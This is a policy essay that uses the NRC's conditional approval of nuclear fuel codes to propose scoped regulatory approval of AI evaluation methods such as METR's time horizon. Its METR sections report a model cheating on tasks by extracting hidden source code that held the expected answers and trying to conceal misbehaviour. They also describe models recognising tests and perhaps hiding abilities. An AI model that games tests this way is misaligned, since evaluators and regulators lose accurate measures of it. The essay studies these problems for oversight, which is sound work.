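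Joy Rempe, another committee member, said that without FRAPCON, the NRC's independent code, the committee wouldn't have had much confidence in what vendors and owners said about plants whose power they wanted to raise. But FRAPCON's developers had so little data that they used all of it to fit the model, leaving none for testing. The code has since been tested against newer measurements, and by 2013 none had required another refit. Its predictions were within about 50 °C of the temperatures measured at Halden, which is roughly the accuracy Halden informally claims for them.

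### Should approval expire?

To prevent a repeat, the NRC added a new kind of condition when it approved PRIME. General Electric's fuel company had to write to the agency every five years, listing any new data and showing that the data didn't change the code's predictions or uncertainties. Clifford said the company would have to simulate the rod from a new Halden test with PRIME and compare the result with the measurements. He wanted a similar condition in all future approvals of fuel codes.

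The committee's debate about this condition raised many of the industry's usual objections to adding more conditions. Armijo feared "perpetual requalification", in which vendors would produce large amounts of analysis for NRC staff to read even when the new data changed nothing. A test rod can take seven or eight years to reach high burnup at Halden, so five years might produce little worth reporting. Graham Wallis, a consultant to the committee, pointed out that the condition could discourage research, because every discovery would create more work for the company that made it. Michael Corradini doubted that faster reporting would achieve much if owners still took 10 or 15 years to adopt a corrected method.

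General Electric's added margin stayed in full force for more than two years after the company submitted its data, which also suggests that restrictions can remain in place after the reasons for them are gone.

The staff held that whoever wants to use a method more widely has to provide the data. If the industry wanted burnups above 62, Clifford said, "the burden of proof would be on them". William Shack, a committee member, supported the five-year letter for a similar reason: companies have the main responsibility for safety, and the letter makes them investigate. Clifford added that a letter reporting larger errors would give the staff a way to reopen the review, which they had lacked with the old codes.

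The staff's argument is stronger where new data are concerned. Vendors know their own codes best, and some pay for private tests at Halden that the NRC's contractors never see. If nothing has changed, a letter saying so should take little work. The weakness in the staff's position is that the company judges its own code, and Studsvik was more willing than the NRC's reviewers to discount the errors in CMS5's predictions. Rempe urged the agency to keep paying for its own reviews of Halden data rather than rely on the companies to report the data.

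Clifford's alternative was a sunset clause, under which approval would lapse after a fixed time. He said an international review of the NRC had recommended something similar. Armijo disliked the five-year letter but would accept an expiry date if the period were much longer, perhaps twenty years. That would have been too long to help here, since about twenty years passed between the first good Halden data and the demand to the eleven reactors. An expiry date also forces a full review even if nothing has changed, and plants could lose a sound method because the reviewers were busy.

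Industry objects to conditions that remain after the reasons for them are gone, while the staff worry that approvals will continue when the evidence behind them is out of date. A scheduled review could address both concerns if the company's letter also had to list the conditions that new data had made unnecessary. The PRIME condition, as Clifford described it, covers only whether the code is still good enough.

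### What a review costs in time and money

NRC staff treat their target times for topical reports as planning figures. A complex review may take longer than its two-year target, and a minor revision may take twelve months instead of the target six.

Actual review times also vary. The second CMS5 review took 15 months, the review of General Electric's gamma scans took 31, and the review of its request to remove the rest of the margin took at most 23. Three reviews are too few for an average, all of them involved large, experienced companies, and the times exclude the companies' preparation. Clifford thought that fitting a new fuel code might take two years and the review another two. A code could then be four years behind the latest measurements when the NRC approves it.

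Delay can therefore harm safety as well as business. While Westinghouse's customers waited for PAD5, they kept using a code known to be wrong, with corrections added. The better model in this case was the one waiting for review, though a quick approval can also be a mistake.

Because the company pays for the review, cost affects which conditions anyone tries to remove. In an invented example, a condition costs each of five plants $100,000 a year in extra fuel, and removing it would take $3 million of new tests and a $1 million review. The plants would save a total of $500,000 a year, so recovering the $4 million would take eight years. If the vendor expects to replace that fuel design in six years, it has no reason to apply, and the condition will stay in force even if the tests would have shown that it was unnecessary.

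## What tests of AI evaluation methods show about their limits

The fault in the old fuel codes lasted well over a decade, partly because only one reactor could take the measurements that revealed it. Faults in AI evaluation methods tend to become apparent sooner, because developers release new models every few months and each release tests the method again. Evaluators have also audited their own test tasks, repeated measurements with different software, and compared scores with what AI systems achieve in real work. Their results show which conditions a regulator might need to attach to the approval of such a method, and when it should refuse approval.

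### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published more than most evaluators about the weaknesses of its own method. Its main measure is the *time horizon*. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model should have a 50 percent chance of completing. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

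According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for times of 1 and 4 hours, this is 2 hours). The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as:

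chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and *b* is 1, the model should succeed on 20 percent of 8-hour tasks and 80 percent of half-hour tasks, so its 80 percent horizon is half an hour.

The curve doesn't show how much success rates vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model's 50 percent horizon is therefore of little use for predicting whether it can do a particular task.

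METR also times people who are new to the task, such as a freelancer in the first hours of a job. An employee who already knows the project would often finish a two-hour task in METR's suite much faster.

### Where the range ends

METR can only estimate a model's horizon if its suite includes some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

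METR's task suite contains few long tasks. The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, had 228 tasks when METR (2026) released it in January, and 31 of them would take a person at least 8 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

Results near the top of the range also depend more on how the data are analyzed. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following random noise too closely. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent but changed those of older models less. A rule like the one for emergency cooling calculations would have required METR to report this error with its estimated effect on each result, which is roughly what METR did voluntarily.

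A numerical limit, like the 8 percent enrichment limit on CMS5, would suit this problem. Evaluators could report horizons up to 16 hours as numbers and anything higher only as "above 16 hours". That result could show that a model had passed a danger threshold of 8 hours, but not that it was still below a threshold of 40 hours. Regulators therefore couldn't use the method to get reassurance about the most capable models, which most need checking.

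METR published results from a newer suite on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results as evidence about how far public models could speed up AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in the news article *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the longest tasks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that the best models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every 3.6 months.

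The new suite has longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human completion times are estimates. METR has therefore extended its range of tasks further than its measurements of people. The NRC did something similar when it approved CMS5 for high burnups mainly because CMS5's results agreed with those of another code.

If the estimates for long tasks were all twice the true times, a reported horizon of 40 hours would really be 20 hours. At the current rate of progress, that error equals 3.6 months. A regulator could add a margin for this error and remove the margin once people had been timed on a sample of the long tasks. This would be expensive, because timing three people on one 40-hour task would take 120 hours of skilled work.

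The approval would also have to name the kinds of task it covers, because a horizon measured on software tasks can't be assumed to apply in a laboratory or a factory. METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models have poor vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on the software tasks, but about two minutes at making coffee in the real world.

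### Changing the tasks changes the trend

METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1 was also a test of the method, because METR remeasured many of the same models. It added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53. If the revised tasks all came from the original suite, METR changed or dropped 40 percent of it. It generally changed or dropped a task because the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong, or a model could easily get credit without doing the work.

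Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Estimates tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones, so progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which raises the horizon's growth over a year from about 10-fold to about 17-fold.

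METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty than the old ones, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new suite better overall, but a regulator that had set a threshold using the old suite would have to set it again.

A condition on CMS5 deals with the same problem by allowing small corrections but requiring NRC approval for new models. For an AI evaluation method, a regulator could approve a named version of the suite and require the evaluator to test several older AI models on both that version and the new one before switching. METR tested 14 models on both versions of its suite. It couldn't test some others on both, partly because their developers had withdrawn them. A regulator might therefore also want developers to keep old models available for testing.

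### Three results for one model

METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, often cheated. METR counts a model as cheating if, to get a better score, it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness, the software that runs the model on the test tasks.

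METR calculated the horizon under three scoring rules:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The highest result is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. If horizons double every 3.6 months, it equals more than 16 months of progress.

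Each rule has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, though an ability to find hidden files may be dangerous in its own right. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which were among those where it most needed data. By contrast, the data GE-Hitachi lost by excluding bundles at the edge of the Cofrentes core hardly mattered to the safety limit.

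METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. In effect, METR used its own method for this model only as a sensitivity study, not as a basis for its decision.

A regulator could make that a general condition. The evaluator would choose a scoring rule before the test, report the result under all three rules, and use the horizon to decide a case only if all three results are on the same side of the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol's three estimates are all above 8 hours, though the first estimate's confidence interval starts at 5. If the threshold were 40 hours, the estimates would fall on both sides of it, and the decision would need other evidence.

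The condition would also need a rule for detecting cheating. METR uses automatic checks followed by human review, so its results depend on what these catch. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators using the same tasks and scoring rule could still get different results.

### The harness

A harness gives a model its tools and manages its memory. METR tested how much the choice matters when it moved from Vivaria, software it had written itself, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It ran five models on the same tasks with both:

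| Model | Horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon with Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The changes went in both directions and were small compared with the confidence intervals. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on the tasks with Vivaria, but only three individual tasks showed a significant difference. When METR repeated the comparison on the new suite with three models, the time horizons were almost identical. For these models and tasks, a modest allowance would cover the effect of the choice of harness.

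The effect can be much larger. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which a player has to work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory.

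Both scores are correct, but they have different uses. The foundation treats the lower one as the fair comparison between models from different companies. A regulator who wants to know what a determined user could do with a model needs the higher one, because such a user would choose the better harness. Both uses require knowing which harness produced the score.

So an approval would have to specify the harness as part of the method, much as the NRC treats the input options as part of a code. If the method is used to judge danger, the approval would also have to require a serious search for a better harness. That requirement is harder to check, because no evaluator can show that it has found the best harness. A result of 62.7 percent with one harness shows that the model can score at least that much, but the model might score higher with another.

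El Filali and Bedar warn that a model may fail badly if the test uses a different prompt format from its training, and that even the spacing between pieces of text can shift scores. An evaluator who doesn't look at the individual runs could therefore mistake a failure caused by the test software for a lack of ability.

### Faulty tasks and withdrawn benchmarks

SWE-bench tests whether models can fix faults that users have reported in public software. In February 2026, El Filali and Bedar praised it for using tasks that programmers do every day. That month, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems, was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

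OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had looked where faults were most likely, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if every other problem was sound, the 82 faulty ones would be more than 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved every problem correctly would then score at most about 84 percent, unless it happened to write its solutions the way the faulty tests expected.

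The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which inflates their scores, while faulty tests lower them. The two errors might cancel for one model but not for another, so a fixed correction wouldn't work. For a safety decision, the faulty tests are the worse problem because they could hide an ability the model has.

OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark it had backed as a replacement, and found faults in about 30 percent of its 731 problems. It stopped endorsing that benchmark as well.

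OpenAI had promoted both benchmarks and then withdrew its support, much as a company can have its own topical report withdrawn at the NRC. But OpenAI's announcements did not bind other developers, who could go on publishing scores. If a regulator had formally approved a benchmark, withdrawing the approval would have some effect, provided that the regulator also had a plan for decisions that already relied on the benchmark. The NRC had no such plan for the old fuel codes.

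FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version, after addressing errors in 42 percent of the problems. The hardest section, Tier 4, shrank from 50 problems to 43. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 percent when Epoch launched it in July 2025. After the correction, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on it, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

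El Filali and Bedar recommend that the best models score between 0.1 and 10 percent on a new benchmark, and they regard one that starts at 80 percent as already useless. Scores on Tier 4 started within the recommended range, but the benchmark still lasted only 14 months. The NRC aims to review a complex new method in two years, so a review at that pace could have approved a benchmark that could no longer distinguish between the best models.

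These audits suggest two conditions for approval. The evaluator should have outsiders check a random sample of tasks beforehand, because checking only failed tasks can't give the overall error rate. After approval, the evaluator should report every fault it finds and how that fault affected past scores. A regulator could require a new review once these effects add up to a fixed amount, as the NRC does when changes in calculated peak cladding temperature total more than 50 °F. The first condition might have prevented people from relying on SWE-bench Verified, though neither would have saved the benchmark.

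### When a model recognises a test

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. Zvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety report, that OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Zvi adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without showing it. Counting visible signs therefore gives only a minimum estimate of how often models know they are being tested.

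Collecting more results of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. If one model behaved well because it was safe and another because it had recognised the test, their results would be the same however many tests the evaluator ran. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, prove a general version of this point for systems that make judgements about people. When two explanations predict the same observations, only a justified assumption or a different kind of evidence can show which is correct.

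METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and disclosed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary test before release can't settle this, because the evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

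This reasoning is sensible, but it makes the evaluation hard to use as a rule. Frequent misbehaviour is evidence against the model, but rare misbehaviour may instead reflect a flaw in the test, so a developer could fairly ask what result would count in its favour.

One answer is to let unfavourable results count in full and treat favourable ones as supporting evidence only. This resembles the NRC's treatment of partial risk assessments, where a high total counts for more than a low one. The comparison is inexact because a model that recognises a test can look either safer or more dangerous than it is. It will often look safer, because it behaves better or hides an ability, but it might also attack a simulated company because it knows the company isn't real. An evaluator would therefore have to examine unfavourable results too before relying on them.

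### Whether scores predict real work

METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work. In earlier studies, it found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. In the second half of 2026, companies began publishing data from their own research departments that allow a more direct comparison.

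OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated success of its agents on tasks from its own research:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

Applying METR's formula to these figures, with about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, gives a 50 percent horizon on OpenAI's own work of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, not far from METR's trend. But the horizon itself is much shorter than the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's new suite, which is about 18 times the October figure.

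By the same rough fit, the 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, because the curve became flatter as the agents improved. This calculation is shaky because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than the ones in the table. Still, it shows how two people using different horizons could disagree about whether the same data show fast progress.

Naam, an author and investor, takes the less favourable reading in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concluding that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He puts the 80 percent horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

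Naam is probably right about the direction, but the size of the gap is uncertain. For his benchmark figures, he converts each model's score on a general index of ability into a time horizon, using a rule of thumb from earlier models, rather than using METR measurements of the model itself. The human times also differ. By Naam's account, METR estimated that an expert in a field might finish up to ten times faster than the people it timed. If OpenAI estimates how long its own specialists would need, that alone could explain much of the gap.

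An average also hides large differences between kinds of work, so no single benchmark score could predict how well agents do at each kind. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few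 of these tasks to support a trend yet.

On this evidence, a regulator could approve the time horizon for comparing models on well-specified software tasks, but would have much less reason to approve it for forecasting how far AI can replace researchers. METR (2026) set a similar limit on its own evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, which assessed whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR used five tasks and had ten working days of access. It stated that the work wasn't meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. METR thus defined a context of use that excludes compliance checks, the use a regulator would care about most.

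Another approach is to measure the outcome directly. Naam recounts that METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Measuring outcomes avoids the artificial tasks, but other causes can produce the same outcome. Anthropic also had parts of the study redacted, so outsiders can't fully check it.

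All of these comparisons concern useful work, so they don't test whether a model that behaves well in an evaluation also behaves well after release, or whether a low score on a dangerous task means that a malicious user would fail too. Testing either would require recording an evaluation's predictions for many models before release, then checking whether the models behave as predicted in use. The events that matter may be too rare for a comparison like the one for the heated rod, where the firm could check 20 predictions against 20 temperatures.

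Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks. An evaluator who runs 10,000 realistic tests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will cause about 100 such incidents daily.

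## Scoped approval for AI evaluation methods: laws, proposals and objections

A regulator would need legal authority to attach conditions like these to an AI evaluation method. In 2026 several American states passed laws on independent checks of AI systems, but most cover who does the checking and leave the choice of tests to evaluators or developers. A pilot programme in Connecticut comes closest to approving a method, because it ties the legal value of a check to the risks and measurements the evaluator named in advance.

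### What the new laws approve

Most of the laws use the term *independent verification organization*, or IVO, for an evaluator that a government designates or licenses to check AI systems. California's governor signed one of these laws, SB 813, on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs, and doesn't require developers to hire one. An applicant has to list the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use, and a designated IVO has to summarize its methods in a yearly report. The agency designates the organization but doesn't have to decide which of the listed methods are good enough, or for which AI systems.

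An earlier draft of the bill would have required the state to develop standards for how auditors assess AI systems, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law only requires the agency to "identify and consider" existing standards when it writes its criteria. The agency could still demand evidence that an applicant's methods work, because the law sets only minimum criteria. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

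The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, the law requires developers of the most capable models to pay an independent third party for an annual compliance audit if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But each developer writes its own framework for assessing catastrophic risks, according to LegiScan's summary of the law, *IL SB0315* (2026). A compliance audit can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but not that the tests were good.

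The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it waiting in committee in September, and in October Kalkar and colleagues still listed its status as introduced. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the bill would have the Commerce Department license IVOs and require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would also develop evaluation frameworks and standards, which makes it the federal body most likely to approve methods one day. The bill might also prevent states from approving methods. According to the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its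 Implementing Office*, it would block new state laws on third-party audits of frontier developers.

| Law or bill | Status | Who must undergo a check | What happens to methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Nobody | Applicants list them; the state designates the organization |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Large frontier developers, yearly | Developers set out their risk assessment in their own frameworks |
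| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026; pilot starts in October 2027 | Nobody | Applicants give metrics, targets and a protocol for each risk; the state approves the scope |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | A federal centre would develop frameworks and standards |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Nobody | The state could withdraw a licence if the methods became obsolete |

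### Connecticut's approved scope

Section 47 of HB 5222, a bill mostly about other subjects, sets up a pilot programme for up to five IVOs that ends on 31 March 2031. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026), an applicant must name each risk it will check and, for each one, propose an acceptable level of risk, metrics, target values for those metrics, and a protocol for evaluating AI models against them.

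For example, an applicant might propose to check that customer-service chatbots don't reveal personal data. The metric could be the share of attempts in which testers extract someone's address, and the target could be fewer than 1 in 1,000. The protocol could call for 5,000 attempts every three months.

If someone sues over injury or property damage caused by an AI model, the developer may present its verification as evidence only if the case concerns a harm within the approved scope. The check for leaked addresses would therefore not help against a claim that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. The words "for the intended application" have a similar effect in the NRC's rule on method changes. The developer also can't present the verification if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO, or failed to make a correction the IVO required. It can never use the verification as evidence against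 enforcement by the state.

The state can suspend an IVO that fails to check models against its stated metrics. It can also suspend one if a verified model causes the kind of harm the programme was meant to prevent and that harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. Events after approval can therefore count against a method, as the measurements at the Halden reactor did against the old fuel codes.

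Unlike NRC approval, Connecticut's pilot doesn't require applicants to compare their method's earlier predictions with what happened later, although the commissioner in charge may ask for more information. An IVO could therefore have a precise metric and target but no validation range. The state also has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, fifteen months after it starts. That is enough time to learn whether companies take part, but probably not enough to learn much about uncommon harms.

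### Europe, NIST and the developers' own ranking

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, published in July 2025, calls for rigorous evaluations but doesn't approve particular ones.

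The advantage of a duty to use the state of the art is that what it requires changes as the science advances. If researchers find a fault in a benchmark, developers can't justify using it by pointing to an old approval. But developers have to judge for themselves when a test is out of date, and they may be reluctant to conclude this about a test that makes their models look good.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also leaves this judgement to others. In its voluntary framework, NIST asks organizations to document their test sets and metrics but doesn't prescribe what counts as sufficient, according to El Filali and Bedar. Mukundan and colleagues add that NIST's accompanying playbook recommends documenting assumptions and responding when people use a system outside the conditions in which it was validated. This resembles a validation range, but NIST doesn't distinguish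 evaluation methods fit for screening from those fit for a final decision.

Some developers separate initial screening tests from tests that supply further evidence. El Filali and Bedar quote a definition of evaluations as tests that give early warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework separated automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives", such as testing by outside experts. The automated tests gave a first indication of whether a model might have crossed a danger threshold, and the deep dives supplied more evidence on whether it had.

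A ranking like this is useful, but a developer can change it without asking anyone. It can also hide how much depends on the cheaper screening test. If only models with high scores are studied further, the screening result is final for every model that scores low. An AI screening test would therefore need to err towards false alarms, as the EPA's screening techniques do.

### Proposals to limit what a result can support

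Kalkar and colleagues propose that each finding by an IVO apply only to the version of the system that the IVO tested, and only to stated uses, users and operating conditions. The record would also list what the IVO left out. An update to the model would require a new review, and a finding about one customer's use of a model wouldn't automatically carry over to another's.

They accept that evaluators can't yet measure everything lawmakers care about. A standards body would therefore separate the requirements that evaluators can already check from those that still lack a reliable method, which would take effect as methods become good enough. Until then, an IVO would have to disclose when no validated method exists for a question. It could also conclude that the evidence is insufficient, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding information.

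Research institutes would run the studies that validate methods, each IVO would have to justify its methods for the question at hand, and an oversight body would judge whether the justification is adequate. The oversight body would also designate each IVO for a defined category of work. An IVO designated to evaluate AI tutors in schools, for instance, couldn't use that designation to assess a model's ability to attack computer networks.

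Kalkar and colleagues cite the NRC's 2005 review plan as a precedent for comparing a method's predictions with experiments. They don't discuss added margins or how the NRC lifts conditions. They acknowledge that most of the bodies in their own plan don't exist yet. Several of the plan's authors work for organizations in the evaluation field, which would grow if governments adopted the plan.

Mukundan and colleagues write about AI systems that judge people, such as hiring software. Their proposal starts from the claims that people want to rely on. For each important claim, an institution would write a *Validity Case* setting out the evidence, assumptions and intended use. An assessor would then reach one of four findings.

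| Finding | What the institution may do |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reword or withdraw it before relying on it |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient | Get better evidence, narrow the use, or not rely on it |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Rely on it for that use only, with monitoring and enforceable restrictions |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | Suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions |

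In their main example, an employer has a model that accurately predicts which employees will still be in their jobs after a year. The employer treats a low score as a sign of laziness and automatically rejects applicants who get one. The model's record supports the prediction, at least for people like those the employer hired before, but it doesn't show that low scorers are lazy or that rejecting them improves recruitment.

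The same distinction applies to a time horizon. An evaluator may have good evidence that a model succeeds on half of the two-hour software tasks in METR's suite, but much weaker evidence that it could do half of the two-hour jobs at an AI company, or that it is safe to release. A regulator that approved "the time horizon" without specifying which claim it could support would invite people to use it for all three.

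Mukundan and colleagues also want restrictions to appear in software and staff procedures, because a limit recorded only in technical documents may not affect what people do. AERMOD's required labels for unapproved options are an example of a restriction that appears in software. Mukundan and colleagues don't claim that the Validity Case works in practice. They want researchers to test, among other things, whether assessors would reach consistent findings.

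### A specimen approval for a time horizon test

Neither proposal includes a finished approval, so the invented example below shows which terms are hard to fill in. Suppose a regulator requires a full review, lasting several months, before a company releases any model that might have a time horizon above 8 hours. The regulator wants to let weaker models skip the review and approves METR's method for identifying them.

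The evaluator takes the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the model's horizon and doubles it. If the answer is below 8 hours, the model may skip the review. The approval contains these conditions:

| Subject | Condition | Evidence that would relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted decision | Whether a model may skip the full review | Comparison of time horizons with the findings of at least 20 full reviews |
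| Tasks | Software tasks that a computer can score | Results from people and models on at least 50 tasks of another kind |
| Range | Up to 16 hours; the evaluator reports anything higher only as "above 16 hours" | Times from three people on each of 20 tasks longer than 16 hours |
| Version | Time Horizon 1.1 | Results for 10 models on the old and new versions, with no horizon changing by more than a quarter |
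| Harness | Inspect and a second harness tuned to the model; the higher result counts | Results for 10 recent models in which the second harness never adds more than 10 percent |
| Scoring | Results with cheating counted as failure, left out, and counted as success; the highest counts | Human review of 500 runs showing that automatic checks catch at least 95 percent of cheating |
| Added margin | Doubling of the upper end of the interval | Tests of 10 recent models with three harnesses, with no two results for a model differing by more than a quarter; the factor then falls to 1.5 |
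| Companion analyses | Expert reading of 100 runs for signs that the model recognized the test or held back, and results on 20 tasks from real work | Two years in which neither analysis changes a decision |
| Errors | Report within 30 days if faults change any past result by more than 20 percent in total | None |
| Expiry | 12 months after approval | Two renewals without a major change; the period then becomes 24 months |
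| Public record | The approval, all results, the software versions and every reported error, but not the tasks | None |

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator tests a small model with both harnesses and under all three scoring rules. The model's measured horizon is between 1.5 and 1.9 hours, and the highest upper end of any confidence interval is 3.3 hours. Doubling that gives 6.6 hours, which is below the threshold, so the model can skip the review. A second model has a measured horizon of 3 hours and an upper end of 5. Doubling that upper end gives 10 hours, so the company has to go through the review even though the measured horizon is well below the threshold.

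GPT-5.6 Sol would also go to review, since the upper end of its interval was 40 hours under METR's standard rule alone. The other leading models of 2026 would go to review too. The approval would therefore not help decide whether the most capable models are safe. It would save work on weaker models, whose horizons the suite can measure because it has enough tasks both shorter and longer than those horizons.

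METR's comparison of five models on two harnesses provides some evidence for a margin of a factor of 2. The largest difference it found was a factor of 1.5, so the margin leaves room for a harness better than either. But five models are a small sample, and harnesses have made much more difference on other benchmarks. The choice of 2 is partly judgement, like the NRC's choice of 0.01 for each of General Electric's errors.

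The expiry date reflects how quickly models change. If the horizons of the best models double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year, and a model that developers now regard as small could soon be much more capable. Meeting the conditions for relaxing the approval would cost money, because timing three people on each of 20 tasks that average 20 hours would take 1,200 hours of skilled work. If the regulator stated the conditions in advance, evaluators could decide whether approval for a wider range is worth the expense.

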